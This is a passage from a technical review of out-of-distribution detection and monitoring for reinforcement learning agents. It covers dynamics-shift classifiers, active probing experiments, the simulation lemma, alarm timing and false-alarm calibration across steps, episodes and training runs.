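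A detector that ignores actions can miss a change in dynamics. In one grid test, the effects of "up" and "down" were swapped between the two environments in a single cell. The data came from an agent that chose actions at random, so the next states were equally common in both environments. An earlier method, whose classifier ignores actions, never succeeded, while the method by Eysenbach and colleagues succeeded in 80% of trials.

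### Why the data have to overlap

The classifiers can compare the dynamics only where both datasets contain similar states and actions. If a new policy always takes actions that the old one never took, both classifiers can recognise the new data from the actions alone. Their probabilities then approach 1, where small errors greatly change the odds. For instance, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 give odds of 9,999 and 999, which would suggest a tenfold change in the dynamics.

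SCOPED's seed tests may be an example of this. The physics and reward formula were the same, so if the perfect separation between seeds is real, the two policies' state-action pairs hardly overlap. The two-classifier method would then provide little basis for confirming that the physics hadn't changed.

Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that every transition possible in the target environment is possible in the training environment. Otherwise, the ratio is infinite. A transition that was impossible in training is strong evidence of a change, but the KL divergence can't measure how large the change is. Such transitions arise easily when each action in a simulator has exactly one outcome, so Eysenbach and colleagues recommend adding noise to the dynamics.

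Even with enough overlap, the dynamics term reflects only the differences that the agent's own actions expose. In one experiment, a simulated arm had a joint that worked in the training environment but not in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the arm without a penalty for the first 100,000 steps, and the estimated difference between the environments grew as the arm learned to use the joint. They then added the penalty, and after about a million steps the estimated difference was zero. The joint still didn't work in the target environment, but the arm no longer made the movements that would reveal this.

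### Running experiments to expose a change

An agent can look for hidden changes by deliberately doing something unusual. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that loses an engine. An autopilot trained in many different winds might mistake the failure for a strong crosswind and send more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might instead turn the aircraft from side to side and notice that it responds poorly.

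GalilAI trains on a family of environments in which some properties vary and others stay fixed. For instance, a robot might practise with blocks of different masses but always have working motors. A new mass is in-distribution, while a weak motor is "out-of-task". If the robot fails to lift a block, either could be the reason. GalilAI then:

1. finds the training environments that most resemble the new one, such as those with heavy blocks
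2. searches for a sequence of actions whose results split these environments and the new one into two clearly separate groups
3. concludes that the new environment is out-of-task if it ends up in a group by itself

Every environment receives the same sequence of actions, so differences in the results can't come from differences between policies. This avoids the main problem with comparing ordinary episodes after retraining. Using a shared sequence also lets the agent test parts of the environment that its usual policy would never reach.

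Sontakke and colleagues tested the method with ten random seeds per condition. On a simulated three-fingered robot, the method detected every change in how often the sensors took readings and raised no false alarms. It also detected large enough changes in the block's mass or the motors' damping.

Results on simulated walking and running robots were more mixed. Wind was relatively easy to detect, but the method often missed a 20% change in the robot's mass on two of the three robots. Gravity was the hardest because the method had to distinguish it from mass, and the method had limited success when gravity was close to normal.

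The agent's experiments can provide clues about the cause. To test gravity, the agent learned to let itself fall, since without air resistance, mass doesn't affect how fast an object falls. To test mass, it learned to do headstands, which reduced the effect of friction by avoiding horizontal movement. But GalilAI only detects whether the environment is out-of-task, so a person still has to infer the cause from the agent's behaviour.

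The method also needs access to the training environments to repeat each experiment there. Deliberately dropping a real robot could damage it. Because the method compares only observations, it would miss a change that affected only the reward.

### When the observations hide the change

The four-part split above assumes that the records contain the true state. If they contain only sensor readings, even a complete change in how the readings depend on the state can be undetectable.

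In the mirrored-camera example by Wibowo and colleagues, the share of left-hand starts falls from 70% to 30% and the camera, accurate until then, becomes mirrored:

| True position and camera reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left, reads "left" | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left, reads "right" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right, reads "right" | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right, reads "left" | 0 | 0.7 |

A detector given both the position and the camera reading could reach an AUROC of 1.0, because no combination of the two appears in both the old and new data. It could do no better than 0.5 with only the first camera reading of each episode, because the camera reads "left" 70% of the time in both datasets.

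A detector that uses actions and successive readings could flag the change once the agent moves, because moving left now makes the camera read "right".

The detector still couldn't tell whether the camera was mirrored or the steering was reversed, because both would produce the same records. Suppose the camera is accurate and the agent starts on the left 70% of the time, but the action Left now moves it right. The first reading is again "left" 70% of the time, and the action Left again leads to the reading "right". Every sequence of actions produces the same readings as with the mirrored camera, so trying more sequences wouldn't help.

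Eysenbach and colleagues show how to split such a difference into separate terms for observations and dynamics, but the calculation requires the true state, which a second camera could provide. A recorded reward for being on the left would also help if the operator knows that the reward function hasn't changed. The reward would coincide with the reading "right" if the camera were mirrored and "left" if the steering were reversed.

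## What should a monitor on a deployed agent treat as in-distribution?

The operator of a deployed agent often has to respond to an alarm before knowing which factor changed. The best reference therefore depends on what the operator needs to find out: whether the agent is behaving as usual, whether the latest training run was normal, whether the agent was built for the task, or whether the machine and its surroundings still respond as expected.

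### Four references

| Reference | What it flags | What it can miss | When to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen policy | Any recorded departure from that policy's usual data, including a new policy in an unchanged environment | Changes that the policy's own actions don't expose | Whenever the policy changes |
| Many seeds of one algorithm | Behaviour outside the range of normal training runs | A fault that makes one policy's data resemble another's | When the algorithm, its settings or the task changes |
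| A family of tasks | Tasks outside the planned range | The wrong task from within the range | When the planned range changes |
| The dynamics alone | Unexpected results of an action | New rewards, and bad decisions under normal physics | When the physics changes for good, or the agent goes beyond the model's data |

The frozen policy is the narrowest reference, so small changes are easier to notice. It suits a machine whose software nobody updates. In the two-corridor example, a monitor built on run A's data would flag even a single visit to the lower corridor, whatever the cause.

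Pooling data from many training seeds prevents some false alarms after retraining but causes the monitor to miss more faults. If the pool includes runs A and B, the lower corridor counts as normal, so a monitor that ignores actions will miss a fault that sends run A's policy there when it chooses Up.

A family of tasks is often wider still. Suppose a robot arm has trained with boxes weighing 1 to 5 kg. A 20 kg box is outside that range, but a monitor that treats the whole range as in-distribution won't flag a 5 kg box, even on a day when every box should weigh 1 kg.

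Safety engineers already write down such ranges. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the standard term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system has to be safe. A system may not have learned to handle everything inside its domain. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images. A monitor could flag the rare sign only if it used the training data as its reference.

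Of the four, only the dynamics don't depend on the policy, at least in principle. In practice, a learned model of them is reliable only for states and actions like those in its data. Even with a perfect model, a monitor that checked only the dynamics wouldn't flag a bad policy, because every transition may follow the usual physics even when a retrained vehicle drives down a flight of stairs.

### Retraining the agent without rebuilding the monitor

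Suppose a monitor's scores on the old policy's normal steps follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a motor fault raises the mean to 3. With a threshold of 1.645, the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of normal steps and detects 91% of faulty ones.

The operator then retrains the agent with a new seed but doesn't change the monitor. The new policy takes actions for which the monitor has little data, so the monitor's scores during normal operation are higher and more variable, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. As a result, 57% of steps now trigger an alarm even though the motor is fine.

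Raising the threshold to 5.29 brings false alarms back to 5%, but the monitor then detects only 44% of faulty steps if the motor fault again raises the mean by 3. The new threshold doesn't improve the poor predictions that caused the extra false alarms. To improve them, the operator has to refit the monitor to the new policy's data.

Those data should come from conditions the operator knows are normal. If the floor became slippery in the week of the retraining, episodes recorded afterwards would make slipping part of the new reference. The operator can check for this by running the old policy again for a few episodes. If it now triggers the old monitor too, the environment has probably changed, since the policy and the monitor haven't. If it doesn't, the new policy is the more likely cause of the alarms, although the old policy may never cross the slippery part of the floor.

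The numbers in this example are invented, and a new seed may cause much less trouble than they show. It may also cause more, since Barkley and colleagues found perfect separation between seeds on two tasks.

### How much return can a change in the environment cost?

The simulation lemma limits the harm that a change of a given size can do to a fixed policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Let ε_R be the largest change in expected reward for any state-action pair, and ε_P the largest L1 distance between the old and new next-state probabilities. In the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives, the expected return from any state changes by at most

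ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)²)

The first term is the discounted sum of a reward error of ε_R on every step, where the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The second term comes from the change of ε_P, which moves at most ε_P/2 of the probability from some next states to others. At worst, that probability moves from a state worth R_max/(1 − γ), the highest possible return, to a state worth 0. The lemma allows for this loss on every step, which multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ).

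With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the dynamics term is 49.5, while the highest possible return is 100. A small change in the dynamics can therefore do far more damage than a reward change of the same numerical size.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the second term is too pessimistic because it counts some losses more than once. An agent that has already ended up in a worthless state can't lose the same return again. For R_max = 1, their limit is

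1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

With the same numbers, this gives 33.8 instead of 50.5. Lobel and Parr also used a two-state example to prove that no smaller limit holds in every case. In a warehouse version of that example, a vehicle earns 1 on every step. After the change, it earns 0.99 and has a 0.5% chance on each step of getting stuck permanently and earning nothing from then on. Its return falls by 33.8, from 100 to 66.2.

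The loss depends on whether the vehicle can recover. If the reward stays at 1, the loss is 33.1 when the vehicle gets stuck for good, but only 0.5 when it gets stuck for a single step each time. The two changes in the dynamics are the same size, and a detector that scores single transitions could give both the same score at the moment the vehicle gets stuck. In the permanent case, that may be the only unusual transition in the run, and the alarm comes too late to help.

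The lemma also uses the largest change anywhere, including places the agent never goes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the change in dynamics over the state-action pairs that the policy visits. A blocked aisle that the vehicle never uses adds nothing to that average. This supports using the deployed policy's own data as a reference, because those data give most weight to the situations that matter most for that policy. After retraining, the vehicle may need the blocked aisle, and the same change could greatly reduce its reward.

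### How much return can a new policy cost?

The performance difference lemma covers the opposite case, in which the policy changes and the environment doesn't. It is the identity from Achiam and colleagues used earlier to explain why equal returns don't imply equal behaviour. Switching from one optimal policy to another doesn't reduce expected return, however much their data differ.

A new policy can behave almost identically to the old one and still earn a much lower return. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the new policy matches an optimal old one except on 1% of its discounted visits, where it takes an action with an advantage of −10. By the performance difference lemma, its expected return is lower by 1/(1 − γ) × 0.01 × 10 = 10. The distance between two policies' data is therefore a poor measure of the harm from retraining. The operator has to test the new policy's return directly, because trained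 policies are rarely proven optimal.

### Detecting a disturbance and preventing an accident

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances. They called an event "critical" if the arm dropped the box onto the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

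To find out which critical events were preventable, they replayed each episode and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the event no longer happened. The last three columns show the results for PEDM, the ensemble detector from their earlier work:

| Disturbance | Successes | Critical episodes | Preventable | AUROC | Alarm in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
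| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The AUROC treats every step in a disturbed episode as OOD, whether or not anything goes wrong, so an alarm in a harmless episode with the heavy box counts as correct. In the last two columns, that alarm counts as false, and an alarm is correct only if it comes early enough to prevent an accident. PEDM and two simpler detectors did well on AUROC, averaging 0.89 to 0.90, but they gave a timely alarm for only 52% to 65% of preventable events and had false-alarm rates of 81% to 85%.

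The choice of standard also affects which detector looks best. On the sphere, all three detectors had AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.98, but the share of timely alarms was 58% for a nearest-neighbour detector, 69% for a sequence predictor and 81% for PEDM.

With the heavy box, PEDM's rates imply about 13 timely alarms before a drop and 39 needless ones, or three needless alarms for each useful one. Never starting the arm would give a better ratio, preventing all 30 drops with 70 needless stops. So PEDM was useful for detecting that something about the box had changed, but not for predicting which of these episodes would end badly. Haider and colleagues similarly describe OOD detection as overly sensitive and not very specific.

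Success is not a good measure of safety either. Of the heavy-box episodes, 82 succeeded and 30 had a critical event, so at least 12 must have included both a drop and a successful delivery.

### Which changes do the most damage?

The HalfCheetah results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, in which noisy observations did more damage than noisy actions, also cover stronger noise and noisy rewards. The noise-free return is 5,751:

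| Where the noise is | Return, noise 0.10 | Return, noise 0.15 | Change from noise-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, during testing | 901 | 616 | 84% and 89% loss |
| Actions, during testing | 3,790 | 3,072 | 34% and 47% loss |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 | 18% and 10% gain |

The first two rows test one trained policy under different conditions. The last row compares policies from different training runs, all tested without noise, so it doesn't show that noisy rewards are harmless to a deployed agent. The gains in that row could partly reflect ordinary differences between runs.

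In the grid experiments by Wibowo and colleagues, the agents kept learning after each change. The averages for DQN imply that, over the next 150 episodes, its success rate was about 55 percentage points lower than in an unchanged run when the view shifted, 44 points lower when the starting position moved, 25 with new rewards, 19 with moving obstacles and 13 with rounded action scores.

This order doesn't carry over to other agents. PPO, which struggled most with moving obstacles, lost little performance when the view shifted. On the robot-hand tasks, PIE-G coped much better with new colours than with a moved camera, but SGQN, another image-based method, lost more of its success rate under the harder colour change (64%) than under the harder camera change (43%). An operator who wants alarms to reflect harm therefore has to test the deployed policy itself under several known changes, since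 the same changes may rank differently for another algorithm.

### Should an alarm wait for evidence of harm?

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build harm into the definition of OOD. Their reference is a family of environments 𝒟, such as rooms with different obstacles, together with one fixed policy π. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. A new family 𝒟′ is OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there:

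C_𝒟′(π) > C_𝒟(π)

Training produces an upper limit on the drone's expected cost that holds with a chosen probability. The detector raises an alarm if the costs in new environments are too high to be consistent with that limit. New wall colours therefore don't count as out-of-distribution if the drone flies as well as before, and easier rooms never do.

For example, suppose the limit is a crash rate of 10%. If it still held, the chance of crashes on both of the first two flights would be at most 1%, so two crashes would be enough for an alarm at the 5% level. (This ignores the small chance that the limit was wrong to begin with.) The alarm needs only two flights of data, but it comes after the drone has crashed twice. Tracking how close the drone comes to obstacles could give an earlier warning. In either case, someone or something has to take the measurement after each run, and a retrained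 policy needs a new limit.

Monitors that look for unfamiliar data can act sooner, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of them don't measure what their users want to know. A classifier's internal features show whether an input resembles the training data in ways that helped with classification. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

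As training data accumulate, a model becomes more certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one test, more in-distribution data made OOD detection worse. This challenges the definition by Sedlmeier and colleagues, which assumes that training reduces uncertainty only for the pairs the agent has trained on.

A model of the data's density doesn't solve the problem either, because the probability that x is OOD depends on how common x is in the new data as well as in the normal data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data that follow a bell curve around 0 and new data that follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data rates values equally far above and below 0 as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Rating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing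 that rule requires knowing which way the data will move.

Their experiments use classifiers and generative models for images and text, not reinforcement learning. The argument carries over most directly to monitors based on uncertainty or density. It is weaker against PEDM, which compares its predicted next state with the real one and so gets new evidence about the dynamics at every step. Barkley and colleagues respond to the criticism by suggesting that the diffusion model train on a broader "foundation" dataset as well as the in-distribution data. For an agent, that dataset could include many seeds and tasks, but the operator would still have to choose which of them count as normal.

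Li and colleagues also recommend deciding whether the aim is to detect a change or to cope with it. For example, if a vehicle could learn to drive at night, training it to do so is better than stopping it every evening.

There is still a good case for flagging unfamiliar data before anyone knows whether they are harmful. An agent's safety has been tested only under particular conditions, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Waiting for a rise in accidents is unacceptable when the first accident could kill someone. Haider and colleagues suggest that treating everything absent from training as unknown may be the most appealing definition for safety, although it leaves no room for generalisation. An alarm then means that the situation is untested, though it may be harmless.

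If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever it prevents an accident with a probability above 0.1%. Less disruptive responses justify more alarms. Hodge and colleagues mention calling a human operator or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance. They add that an alarm can be a reason to retrain the agent, rebuild the detector and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe.

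### False alarms per step, episode and training run

Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The false-positive rate also needs a unit.

A rate of 5% may sound low, but if it applies to each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode is

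1 − 0.95²⁰⁰ = 99.996%

Even the 1% false-alarm rate per step that Haider and colleagues use would produce a false alarm in about 40% of 50-step episodes. To limit false alarms to 5% of 200-step episodes, the rate would have to be about one in 3,900 steps.

Real steps aren't independent, and false alarms often come in clusters, so the share of episodes with an alarm may be much lower than it would be if steps were independent. The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole episodes, as DEXTER+C does.

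An operator can't estimate how much scores vary between seeds from one policy's normal episodes, however many there are. To check whether a newly trained agent is a normal product of its training process, the operator has to treat each training run as one unit. The conformal method then applies as before, with runs in place of transitions. Suppose the same detector gives one overall score to each of n calibration runs and to the new run, and raises an alarm if the new run's score is the highest. If every ordering of the scores is equally likely, the false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties.

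A rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 calibration runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99. Ten runs, the number of seeds in several of the experiments described earlier, can't give a rate below 9.1%. The run that supplied the detector's training data doesn't count towards the 19, because its scores may be unusually low. Training methods that make runs behave alike could make an abnormal run stand out more, but they wouldn't reduce the number of calibration runs needed.

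The calibration runs also have to go through the same selection as the deployed run. If a team trains five policies and deploys the best, each calibration unit should be the best of five policies, so 19 units would take 95 training runs.

### What a study should report

A study of a monitor should state which factor changed and whether the policy was frozen, retrained or still learning. It should also say whether the monitor received actions and rewards, since this limits which changes it could detect. With those settings fixed, four tests would show how far an alarm depends on the policy. Each compares new data with normal episodes from the original policy that the monitor didn't train on:

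| New data | What the AUROC shows |
|---|---|
| Same trained policy, unchanged environment | Whether the test is fair; it should be close to 0.5 |
| Policies from new seeds, unchanged environment | How strongly retraining alone affects the scores |
| Same trained policy, one factor changed | Whether the monitor detects the change |
| Policies from new seeds, same factor changed | The combined effect of retraining and the change |

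The first two rows are the same-seed and new-seed controls. If the new-seed control gives an AUROC near 1.0, the study should compare the new policies' scores in the changed environment with their scores in the unchanged one. Reporting the return in all four cases would show whether the changes that triggered alarms also did harm.
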